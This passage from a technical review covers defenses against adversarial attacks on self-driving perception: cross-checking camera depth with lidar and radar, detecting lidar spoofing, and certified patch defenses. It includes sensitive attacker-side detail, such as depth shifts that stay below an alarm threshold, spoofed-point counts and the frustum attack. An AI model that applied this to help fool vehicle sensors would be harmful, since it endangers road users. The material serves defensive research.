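It then projects each lidar point into the image. If $\mathbf{X}_L$ is the point in the lidar's coordinates, and $R$ and $T$ are the rotation and shift found during calibration, then

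$$(x,y,z) = R\,\mathbf{X}_L + T, \qquad u = f\frac{x}{z} + c_u, \qquad v = f\frac{y}{z} + c_v,$$

where $f$ is the focal length and $(c_u, c_v)$ the image center. The software compares the depth map at $(u,v)$ with the measured distance. Some depth maps contain the distance along the line of sight and others only its forward component $z$. At 360 pixels from the center, these differ by 12%, so confusing them would look like an attack.

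A gap of 2 m matters more at 10 m than at 60 m, where depth networks are less precise. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, suggest dividing the gap by the expected errors:

$$e = \frac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sigma_c + \sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $d_c$ is the camera's depth, $d_r$ the range sensor's, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ their usual errors, and $\epsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the network is typically off by 9% of the distance and the lidar by 0.1 m. If an attack moves a van from 20 m to 40 m, $e$ is about 5.4. For the attack by Zhang and colleagues that moved a car from 20 m to 80 m, it is about 8.

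If the alarm triggers at $e = 2$, an attacker can make a van at 20 m appear anywhere between about 17 and 25 m without setting it off, and a van at 60 m anywhere between about 51 and 73 m. These limits hold even if the attacker knows the formula, as long as the lidar is intact and $\sigma_c$ is a fixed percentage. If the network estimates its own uncertainty, the attacker can also try to raise $\sigma_c$, which would lower $e$.

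If a network outputs only relative depth, the software has to find the factor that converts it to metres. Fitting this factor to the lidar points in each frame cancels any attack that doubles the depth of the whole scene, so the resulting depth is correct but the attack goes undetected. If a patch changes only the depth of a van, most of the other points still give the right factor, and the van's depth visibly disagrees with the lidar.

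A single disagreement between the lidar and the camera's depth map means little, since a raindrop or a slightly misplaced edge can cause one. The software should group neighboring points and raise an alarm only when many of them disagree in the same direction, preferably over several sweeps. The lidar also gives the car a second distance for the van, which an alarm based on image edges does not, and the car can use that distance if it has reason to trust the lidar.

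### Gaps between the measurements

A depth map has a value for every pixel, while lidar measures only where its beams land. If a lidar's beams are 0.4° apart vertically and 0.2° apart horizontally, a square metre at 20 m spans about 2.9° each way and receives about 7 rows of 14 points, or about 100 points. At 60 m, it spans less than 1° each way and receives about 11.

| Surface facing the car | Points at 20 m | Points at 60 m |
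|---|---|---|
| Van rear, 2 × 2 m | 410 | 46 |
| Square of 1 × 1 m | 100 | 11 |
| Patch, 0.5 × 0.5 m | 26 | 3 |

At a focal length of 720 pixels, the camera has about 13 pixels for every lidar point. This density of lidar points is enough to check a van at 20 m. A rule that requires 20 disagreeing points would also catch an error confined to the small patch at 20 m, but would miss it at 60 m, where only three points land on the patch. A signpost 10 cm wide can fall between two columns of beams at 60 m and receive no points.

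Surfaces and weather can also leave gaps or errors in lidar data. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, note that a lidar receives no signal from materials that absorb or transmit its light, that reflective surfaces can produce false readings, and that heavy rain, fog and snow disrupt measurements. They add that a lidar interprets a missing signal as the absence of an object, which would be a mistake in a consistency check. If the camera shows a glass door at 10 m and no pulse returns from the glass, the software should treat that area as unchecked. If pulses pass through the glass and return from a wall behind it, the sensors will disagree even without an attack.

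Radar works better in darkness and fog and also measures how fast an object is approaching. But its angular resolution is lower than that of cameras and lidar, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. If a radar can separate two objects only when they are at least 3° apart, they must be about 1 m apart at a distance of 20 m and 3 m apart at 60 m. At 60 m, a reflection from a motorcycle could be mistaken for one from the van beside it.

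Many automotive radars also don't measure height. A reflection at 50 m might come from a car or from a sign above the road, and the software can't tell which row of the image to compare it with. Newer radars that measure elevation reduce this problem. Radio waves can bounce off a guardrail before reaching a vehicle, which makes the radar show a vehicle where there is none. A radar check that reacted to every such reflection would give constant false alarms.

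Radar's speed measurement provides a second test that can partly make up for this. Suppose a car approaches a van at 5 m/s and a patch doubles the van's estimated depth in every frame. The depth map then shows the van going from 40 m to 30 m in one second, a closing speed of 10 m/s, while radar measures 5 m/s. The test fails when the two vehicles drive at the same speed, because both closing speeds are then zero.

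### Merging the sensors is not the same as comparing them

Many systems with several sensors use sensor fusion instead of comparing the sensors' outputs. One network receives data from the camera and the range sensor and produces a single result. Early fusion combines the raw or lightly processed data, mid-level fusion combines features from separate encoders, and late fusion combines results near the end. A fused network may be more accurate than one with a camera alone, but its design doesn't guarantee that the result will follow a correct radar measurement rather than a false image.

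Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested this on five networks that combine camera and radar data, three of which estimate depth. They used nuScenes, a set of street recordings with camera, radar and lidar data. They attacked the front camera with various kinds of blur and a simulated added lens, and left the radar data unchanged. The table gives the mean absolute depth error in metres at the strongest setting of three attacks. For RC-PDA, it shows the lower of two sets of results.

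| Network | No attack | Gaussian blur | Vertical motion blur | Added lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PDA | 0.83 | 1.91 | 2.28 | 1.75 |
| Cam&mmWave | 2.04 | 10.53 | 10.42 | 7.74 |
| DORN with radar | 2.38 | 4.68 | 10.33 | 4.20 |

All three networks had intact radar data throughout, yet their errors at least doubled in most cases. The 251% increase in depth error that Zhou and colleagues report for even the weakest vertical blur applies to Cam&mmWave. The same blur raised the error of DORN by 104% and that of RC-PDA by 48%.

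Attacks on the radar data had much less effect. Tripling the radar distances raised the depth error by 13% to 21%, and deleting 70% of the radar points raised it by 2% to 4%. Zhou and colleagues explain that the networks rely mainly on the dense camera image and use radar as a supplement. Camera attacks also affected the two object-detection networks more than radar attacks did.

Object-detection networks also filter the radar data, commonly by finding candidate objects in the image first and then keeping only the radar points that fit them. This makes false radar points mostly harmless, but it can also remove the evidence of an attack on the camera. If the attack hides a van from the camera, the network may discard the van's radar reflection because it fits no object in the image. A consistency check should therefore use the radar data before this filtering.

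These attacks weren't optimized against any network, and each affected only one sensor. Zhou and colleagues propose a system that estimates each sensor's reliability, compares the sensors and gives less weight to the one it rates less reliable. They present it as a research direction and did not test it.

### Comparing lidar with stereo depth

The closest thing to a direct test is *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The smallest system in the paper has one lidar and two cameras. The stereo network PSMNet computes a disparity map from the two camera images. The software also converts the lidar distances to disparities and projects them into the image from one of the cameras, the reference camera, so that both maps have the same units and viewpoint.

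At each pixel with a lidar value, the two disparities count as inconsistent if they differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the smaller one. The disparity error of the frame is

$$E = \frac{\text{number of inconsistent pixels}}{\text{number of pixels with a lidar value}}.$$

The system raises an alarm if $E$ exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold by collecting values of $E$ from clean frames and choosing the share $r$ of those values that may exceed it.

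They simulated attacks on 1,000 sets of KITTI data. They added a round patch of laser-like glare to the camera images, with a radius of 187 to 375 pixels in an image 375 pixels high. They also inserted a false object into the lidar data, 2.5 m wide and 1.5 m high, 6 to 10 m ahead. One detector that uses lidar reported the false object as an obstacle in 986 of 1,000 cases, and the glare reduced an image-based detector's average precision for cars from 84.62% to 61.53%.

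Fewer than 20% of the pixels were inconsistent in most clean frames, compared with more than 25% in most attacked frames. Zhang and colleagues tested all seven combinations of attacked sensors and, with $r$ at 1%, detected 99.89% of attacks on average. A similar system with three cameras and no lidar detected 99.97%. When they compared the objects found by each sensor instead of the pixels, they detected at most about two thirds of the attacks. An object detector may miss glare that covers only road, but comparing depths can still detect it.

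As with the detector by Klingner and colleagues, the false alarm rate is set in advance on clean frames. Even with $r$ at zero, about one new frame in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 earlier values. At ten frames per second, that means 36 false alarms an hour.

Smaller attacks were much harder to detect. In a further test with $r$ at 1%, the detection rate exceeded 90% when glare covered 23.71% of the image but was low when it covered between 5% and 15%. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the object detector YOLOv3 still worked well at those sizes. That argument doesn't apply to depth patches. The rear of a van 20 m away fills only about 1% of such an image. Even if every lidar point on it disagreed with the camera, $E$ would rise by only one or two percentage points, which could easily fall within the normal variation between clean frames. A check for patches therefore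 has to group neighboring points.

Zhang and colleagues chose stereo depth because it was more accurate. They gave an error below 2% for the stereo network PSMNet and around 9% for DORN, then one of the best monocular networks. In the KITTI geometry used earlier, where a point at 20 m has a disparity of 19.4 pixels, a depth estimate that is 9% too far fails their pixel test at any distance below about 11 m. Much of the road just ahead of the car could then look inconsistent even without an attack. A monocular version would need wider tolerances, like those in the example with $e = 2$, and would therefore miss smaller attacks.

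The check should still catch large depth errors. In the strongest case, the scratched covers tested by He and colleagues changed a car's estimated distance from about 20 m to 26 m, just beyond the 25 m limit in that example. But this is a calculation based on separate experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested neither monocular depth nor optimized patches. Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested monocular depth combined with radar but did not run a separate check.

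### Finding the faulty sensor

If the camera places a van at 40 m and the lidar places it at 20 m, at least one of them is wrong. A patch may have fooled the camera, or someone may have sent false pulses to the lidar. Always using the shorter distance would avoid many collisions, but it would also let anyone who can create a false lidar object stop the car. Zhou and colleagues likewise point out that disagreement between a camera and radar often doesn't reveal which sensor is faulty.

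More sensors can resolve this if they fail separately. Zhang and colleagues used a lidar and three cameras, one of them the reference, and made three comparisons. Each comparison uses the reference camera and two other sensors, and raises an alarm if any of the three is under attack. The combination of alarms identifies the attacked sensor. The last column gives the share of attacks for which this identification was correct, with $r$ at 1%.

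| Sensor attacked | Lidar and camera 1 | Lidar and camera 2 | Cameras 1 and 2 | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm | |
| Lidar | alarm | alarm | no alarm | 98.8% |
| Camera 1 | alarm | no alarm | alarm | 97.0% |
| Camera 2 | no alarm | alarm | alarm | 97.6% |
| Reference camera | alarm | alarm | alarm | 99.2% |

The average was 98.15%. It fell to 95.75% with $r$ at 5%, because one false alarm is enough to change the combination.

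Zhang and colleagues also prove that with one lidar and $n$ cameras, where $n$ is at least three, the method can identify up to $n-2$ attacked sensors. This limit leaves at least three sensors intact. If the reference camera is one of them, comparing it with two other intact sensors raises no alarm, which shows that all three are sound. The software can then test every other sensor against them. If every comparison raises an alarm, the reference camera must be faulty, so the software removes it, chooses another and starts again. The method can therefore identify one attacked sensor out of four, or up to three out of six.

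The proof assumes that a comparison raises an alarm if and only if one of its sensors is under attack. The results for small patches of glare show that this assumption can fail. A printed pattern causes a worse failure because all the cameras see it. If the pattern makes both pairs of cameras place a van at 40 m, while the lidar correctly measures 20 m, both comparisons with the lidar raise an alarm, but the comparison between the two camera pairs does not. In the table, this combination of alarms means that the lidar is under attack, so the system would reject the only correct measurement.

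A third sensor is more useful if it measures distance in a different way. If lidar and radar both place the van at 20 m and three cameras place it at 40 m, the two range sensors deserve more weight than a simple count would give them.

Zhou and colleagues suggest also predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the car's movement, then checking which sensor's data doesn't match the prediction. This could work when glare suddenly hits a camera. It would help less with a lens fitted before the trip or a patch on a van that the car has followed for a minute, because the earlier frames contain the same error.

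### Checking the lidar for false objects

An attacker can fool a lidar by sending it pulses that resemble its own reflections. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes three such attacks, which could add as many as 10 false points in 2017, 100 in 2019 and 200 in 2020. The later attacks arranged the points so that an object detector reported a vehicle that did not exist.

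A real car seldom appears suddenly a few metres ahead, and the 3D-TC2 defense relies on this. A network called MotionNet uses the previous 20 lidar frames to predict an overhead map of the current scene, with a class for each cell, such as vehicle, pedestrian or background. At the same time, an ordinary object detector processes the current frame. For each object it detects, the software counts the predicted classes in the cells the object covers. If the most common class differs from the detected one, the software flags the object as a possible fake.

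The 3D-TC2 paper tested two object detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, on 362 nuScenes frames with false objects inserted 5 to 8 m ahead. The table shows how often each detector accepted the false objects and how often 3D-TC2 flagged the accepted ones.

| False object | Accepted, PointPillars | Flagged, PointPillars | Accepted, SECOND | Flagged, SECOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 97.5% | 98.6% | 96.4% | 98.3% |
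| Pedestrian | 89.8% | 56.9% | 43.6% | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 94.2% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 45.8% |

The check worked well for cars and ran at about 41 frames per second with PointPillars, but it did much worse for pedestrians. The 95% for cyclists is probably misleading, because MotionNet rarely recognizes real cyclists. Close to the car, only 1.2% of the cells inside cyclists' boxes had the cyclist label. A rule based on the most common class would therefore flag many real cyclists as fakes.

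All the attacks lasted a single frame. An attacker who keeps a false car in view for 20 frames gives it the history that MotionNet checks for, and You et al. leave such attacks to future work. They also expect the method to miss an object that an attacker keeps hidden throughout the approach.

3D-TC2 could help check whether a car's lidar is reliable before the car uses it to correct the camera's depth map, but it checks only detected objects, not individual distances. If false pulses moved some of the points on a real van from 20 m to 30 m, the detector might still report a van where MotionNet predicts one, and the check would pass.

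### Attacks on camera and lidar together

Researchers have also built attacks that affect both sensors, nearly always against object detectors. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects from 2021 that evaded every fusion-based detector tested, and a single object from 2024 that attacked camera, lidar and radar at once. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several moments in time. Cui and colleagues changed the colors, and sometimes the shape, of a simulated traffic cone so that detectors would overlook it. Some of the detectors combine the current lidar sweep with nine or ten earlier ones, so they computed how the cone would reflect the beams in each sweep.

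Such an object matters to a depth check if it changes the measured distances, not just the detector's output. A slightly dented cone 15 m away still reflects pulses from about 15 m, so comparing lidar points with the depth map could still work even if the detector misses the cone. This is another reason to compare the measured points before any detector processes them.

False lidar points are more dangerous because they change the distances. The survey also covers the 2022 frustum attack, which used false lidar points to fool all eight detection systems in the study, including some that used only lidar and some that also used a camera. The points lie in the same direction as a real object in the image but at a different distance, so a system that compares only image positions detects no mismatch. A depth map would expose the difference, provided the camera's depth was correct.

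Khan and Hasan simulated false data for both the camera and the lidar. They pasted a car or pedestrian into the image and added matching lidar points 20 to 40 m ahead. In 400 KITTI scenes, the detection system accepted the false object 85.5% of the time (88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians). They conclude that false data can defeat fusion when it agrees across both sensors.

The experiment doesn't establish this, and the pasted image may have contributed little or nothing. The system was built around PointPillars, which normally uses only lidar points, and Khan and Hasan report no test with the false points alone. In experiments by You and colleagues, false lidar points alone made PointPillars accept a car in 97.5% of frames, though at closer range.

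Doing this on a road would also be harder. Khan and Hasan assume that the attacker aims an infrared projector at a moving car's camera and a second device at its lidar. The attacker would have to estimate the sensors' relative positions and get both signals into the same measurement cycle, which lasts tens of milliseconds. Khan and Hasan built neither device and leave a physical test to future work.

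Hiding a van's true distance is even harder than adding a false object. If a patch moves the van from 20 m to 40 m in the depth map, the attacker must also suppress or replace most of the lidar points on it. With the beam spacing used above, the van has about 410 points at 20 m and would have only about 100 at 40 m. The 2020 attack could produce only half as many false points as the van has at 20 m. Better equipment would shift these limits, but an attacker who can print a patch for a few dollars would still need a second device that tracks the car's lidar as both vehicles move.

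## Can protection against a patch be guaranteed for depth or flow?

Researchers have tested the filters, the lidar checks and the other checks only against attacks they thought of. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output by more than a stated amount, however much the attacker knows. Certified defenses against patches exist for networks that label whole images or individual pixels. Searches of preprints up to late 2026 found none for monocular depth, stereo depth or optical flow, although one may exist under another name. There are therefore no certified bounds, errors on unattacked images or running times to report for these tasks. A proof for depth would be short, but the masks it relies on can hide the object whose distance the car needs.

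### What a certificate covers

Suppose an attacker may put any pattern into one square of the image, up to $p$ pixels wide, at any position. Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be the set of all images this can produce from a clean image $x$. For a classifier $F$ and an image with the correct label $y$, a certificate guarantees that

$$F(x') = F(x) = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{A}(x).$$

A depth map consists of numbers, so a certificate for it would limit the change at each pixel $i$ to a stated number of metres $b_i$:

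$$|D_i(x') - D_i(x)| \le b_i \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{A}(x).$$

These guarantees cover patterns from an attacker who knows the whole defense, so nobody has to search for a stronger attack. But they hold only within their stated limits. The size limit is in pixels, and a printed patch grows in the image as the car approaches. At a focal length of 720 pixels, a patch half a metre wide spans 18 pixels at 20 m and 50 pixels at 7.2 m. The smallest patch Mathew and colleagues used on KITTI was also 50 pixels wide. A defense certified for that size would lose its guarantee once the car came within 7.2 m of the half-metre patch.

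The depth bound is also measured from the defended system's own output on the clean image. If that output puts a van at 20 m when it is really 25 m away, the certificate limits only how far an attack can shift the estimate from 20 m.

Researchers usually run the certification on test images with known labels and report the share that passes, called certified accuracy. This share estimates how often the protection will hold on the road, but it does not certify any particular frame. A frame from the road may already contain a patch, a problem that *MRCert* (2026) addresses for systems that predict labels.

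### Masking to protect a single label

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) protects a classifier by masking different parts of the image in turn. The masks overlap so that any patch up to $p$ pixels wide fits inside at least one of them. If neighboring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each must be $p + s - 1$ pixels wide. For an image 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide (2% of the image) and six mask positions in each direction, the masks start 33 pixels apart and are 64 pixels wide, so each hides about 8% of the image.

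The classifier labels all 36 masked images. If the labels agree, the defense outputs that label. Otherwise, for each mask whose label differs from the majority, it adds every mask in the set as a second mask and classifies the resulting images. If all the labels for one of those first masks agree, the defense outputs that label. If none of the first masks passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

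The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. In the attacked image, one mask covers the patch and gives the correct label, so the masks in the first round can't all agree on a wrong one. That label also stays correct whatever second mask the defense adds. Any other first mask may leave part of the patch visible and give a wrong label, but one of the second masks then covers the patch and restores the correct label, so a wrong label can't pass the second round.

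The condition fails when a mask hides the details needed to classify the image. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic-sign images with ordinary classifiers, because one mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes two signs. Training a classifier on masked images raised the certified share from 4.8% to 60.0%.

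More patches also weaken the guarantee. On 500 images from ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% for two patches of 1% each. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels.

PatchCleanser has to run the classifier at least 36 times per image. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, save time by running the first part of the network once and masking its features instead of the image. This works only if each feature depends on a small region of the image, its receptive field. If the region is $r$ pixels wide and neighboring features are $s$ pixels apart, a patch can corrupt at most

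$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features in each direction. With a 32-pixel patch, a receptive field of 33 pixels and features 8 pixels apart, that is 8 of the 28 features in a row. If each feature depends on the whole 224-pixel image, the formula gives 32, so the patch can corrupt all of them and masking can't remove it. *PatchGuard* (2020) had already used small receptive fields in this way.

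The table compares these defenses on ImageNet with a 2% patch. Xiang and colleagues measured the speeds on one workstation graphics card.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, no defense | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, intermediate | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
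| PatchCURE, among the fastest | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |

PatchCURE can match the speed of an undefended classifier, but it requires a modified and retrained network. An engineer who has to keep an existing depth network could not use it.

### A label for every pixel

Segmentation is closer to depth estimation because the network has to produce an output even for masked pixels. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) fill in the masked areas before running an unchanged segmentation network. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, can either recover the correct labels or detect an attack.

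For recovery, the defense divides the image into columns as wide as the largest patch and makes five masked versions. Each shows every fifth column, so each column is visible in only one version. A patch can overlap at most two neighboring columns, so it affects at most two versions. The defense fills in the gaps, segments all five versions, and takes a vote at each pixel. If all five versions agree on the clean image, at least three still agree under attack, and the label can't change. In general, if a patch can affect $T$ of $K$ versions, the proof requires $K \ge 2T + 1$.

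On ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes, the defense certified the correct label for 46% of pixels against a patch covering 0.5% of the image. Each version shows only a fifth of the real image, which greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. The usual segmentation score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 53.1% to 24.9%. Certifying 2,000 images took about 1.2 hours on five graphics cards, or more than 2 seconds per image.

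The defense performed worst on small objects. It certified an average of 41% of each class's pixels for classes that fill large parts of an image, such as roads and buildings, but 13% across all classes. Yatsura and colleagues point out that a patch can cover a small object completely, leaving nothing to recover.

Detection needs much less masking. The system keeps the ordinary segmentation, so the output stays as accurate as before, and compares it with segmentations of copies of the image that each have one column hidden and filled in. If they all agree at a pixel on the clean image, a patch can't change that pixel's label without causing a disagreement. For a 1% patch, the defense certified 64% of pixels, but it raised false alerts on 20% of the correctly labeled pixels in clean images.

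### The median of several depth maps

Voting doesn't work for depth, because five versions that all give the label "vehicle" will still give five slightly different distances. The average isn't safe either, because a single false value can shift it a long way. There is a limit to how far a single false value can shift the median, the middle value when all values are in order.

Suppose nine differently masked images give these depths, in metres, for one pixel on a van:

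$$19.2,\; 19.5,\; 19.8,\; 20.0,\; 20.1,\; 20.3,\; 20.6,\; 21.0,\; 24.0.$$

The median is the fifth value, 20.1 m. If a patch can affect at most three of the nine predictions, an attacker can lower the median most by changing three of the higher values to almost zero. Those three then come first, followed by 19.2 and 19.5, so the fifth value is 19.5 m. Raising the three lowest values above the others instead makes the fifth value 21.0 m. Whatever such a patch looks like, the median stays between 19.5 and 21.0 m.

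In general, let $d_{(1)} \le \dots \le d_{(K)}$ be the clean predictions in order, with $K$ odd, and let $c = (K+1)/2$ be the middle position. If a patch affects at most $T$ predictions, the median under attack satisfies

$$d_{(c-T)} \le \text{median} \le d_{(c+T)}.$$

The limits in the example widen to 19.2 and 24.0 m if four predictions are affected, and the attacker controls the median if five are. The average offers much less protection. It starts at 20.5 m, but raising only the three lowest predictions to 80 m moves it to 40.7 m.

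The car can also apply this formula to a frame that may already contain a patch, without knowing the true depth. The clean and attacked lists differ in at most three values, so the clean median must lie within three places of the middle of the car's list. However, the attacker can make this interval too wide to be useful. If the three lowest values are raised to 80 m, the median is 21.0 m, still close to its clean value, but the interval runs from 20.1 to 80 m, so the car can't tell that the median is usable.

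### Why depth needs more of the image

The nine predictions agreed closely because each masked image was assumed to show enough of the van. But a patch affects few of the masked images only if each one shows little of the original. The masks in PatchCleanser hide so little that a patch could remain at least partly visible in 35 of the 36 masked images, and a median is reliable only if the patch affects fewer than half of the predictions.

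With the column masks of Yatsura and colleagues, a patch can appear in at most two of the five masked versions of an image. On a KITTI image 1,242 pixels wide, with patches up to 50 pixels wide, each version would show 50-pixel strips separated by 200-pixel gaps. The rear of a van 20 m away is 72 pixels wide, so it overlaps only two or three adjacent strips. Each of those strips appears in a different version, so at least two of the five versions show none of the van's rear.

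Suppose three versions show part of the van and give depths of 19.8, 20.1 and 20.6 m. In the other two, the software has filled the gap with the house behind the van, and the network estimates 40 and 41 m. The median, 20.6 m, is a good estimate. But a patch can affect two versions, so the guaranteed interval runs from 19.8 to 41 m, and the attacker could double the van's estimated distance. Using nine versions of the same kind would be worse, because at least six would show no van and the median would be the distance to the house even without an attack.

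The van is sure to appear in all five versions only if it is more than 200 pixels wide, which means it must be closer than about 7.2 m. At those distances, a patch half a metre wide exceeds the 50-pixel limit, so the defense could not guarantee a useful depth for this van and patch at any distance.

A visible strip may not contain enough information to determine depth. Yamanaka and colleagues consider even a whole image insufficient, and a strip contains less. Vertical strips at least keep the full height of the scene. Yatsura and colleagues found that columns worked better than rows for segmentation, probably because a column crosses the horizon and shows most of the background. Hu and Okatani got fairly accurate depth from a small share of the pixels, but a network chose those pixels after seeing the whole image, so a patch could influence the choice.

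Detection would let the depth network see more of the image. The car would compute the ordinary depth map and compare it with depth maps from copies of the image, each with one column hidden and filled in. It would raise an alarm at any pixel where one of these maps differed from the ordinary one by more than a tolerance $\tau$. One copy hides the patch completely, so its depths are the same with and without the attack. If neither the clean nor the attacked frame triggers an alarm at a pixel, both ordinary depths are within $\tau$ of that copy's depth and so within $2\tau$ of each other. With a tolerance of 2 m, an undetected patch could then change the van's estimated depth by at most 4 m.

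This too is only a calculation, and false alarms could make the method impractical. If a column hides the whole van, that version shows the house, and the alarm sounds on a clean frame. The columns can therefore be at most 71 pixels wide, so that part of the 72-pixel van stays visible. Covering every 50-pixel patch then takes 55 versions per frame. He and colleagues measured 15 ms per run for md4all. At that speed, the depth network alone would need more than 0.8 seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 m. An attacker could also set off the alarm deliberately.

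### Two frames to mask

Optical flow is harder to protect because a patch on a vehicle can move between the two frames. With the column masks, the patch can overlap two columns in the first frame and two others in the second, so it affects up to four versions instead of two. The defense then needs at least nine versions, each showing a ninth of the image.

The network also has to find the same content in both frames. Suppose a cyclist moves 30 pixels to the right and the visible strips are 50 pixels wide. Three fifths of the points visible on her in the first frame will be behind a mask in the second, so they have no match. If she moves 50 pixels, none of the points have a match. To keep them visible, the masks would have to follow her movement, which the network hasn't yet estimated. Software can fill the gaps with plausible road for a segmentation network, but this doesn't work for flow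 because the apparent motion between two separately invented pieces of road is unrelated to the real motion.

Comparing smaller regions would limit how far a patch's influence spreads, but could make the network's matching less reliable. Schrodi and colleagues traced FlowNetC's vulnerability to patches partly to the small size of the regions it compares.

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) uses optical flow to describe how an attacker alters a video, but its guarantees do not cover the flow that a network estimates.

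### Guarantees for numbers under faint perturbations

Certificates for networks that output numbers do exist for small changes to the whole image. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, certify the corners of the boxes that an object detector draws. They run the detector on many copies of the image with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and take the median of each coordinate. If the attacker's perturbation has a size of at most $\epsilon$, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original results:

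$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\epsilon = \sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If a depth network's estimates at these percentiles were 19.6 and 20.7 m, the median could not leave that range. The corresponding bound for an average depends on the full range of possible outputs. With depths between 0 and 80 m and an average of 20 m, it would guarantee only a value between about 4 and 50 m, however closely the noisy copies agreed.

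This method does not protect against patches. Chiang and colleagues measure a perturbation's size as the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and show certificates for sizes up to 0.36. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing a square of 50 × 50 pixels from black to white in all three color channels is a perturbation of size about 87.

*Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies median smoothing to image-quality scores. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use the average instead, but calculate its bound from how much the output varies under noise. If the variance is at most $C$ and the largest acceptable change in the output is $t$, their basic certificate covers perturbations up to

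$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\left(1 + \frac{t^2}{C}\right)}.$$

If a depth estimate has a standard deviation of 1 m under noise and a change of 2 m is acceptable, $R$ is about $1.27\sigma$. Including the output's gradient gives a tighter guarantee. Zhang and Frank tested the method on estimating the rotation of handwritten digits, which requires one number per image. They describe certified regression as under-explored.

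A KITTI depth map has about 466,000 numbers, and a certificate based on random noise has a small chance of being wrong for each one. If that chance is 0.1%, about 466 pixels per frame could have a false guarantee. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) corrects for this when certifying many labels at once, and reaches a certified pixel accuracy of up to 88% on Cityscapes street scenes. With a simple correction, 99.9% confidence in an entire depth map would require lowering the chance of error at each pixel to about two in a billion, which would take more noisy copies of every frame.
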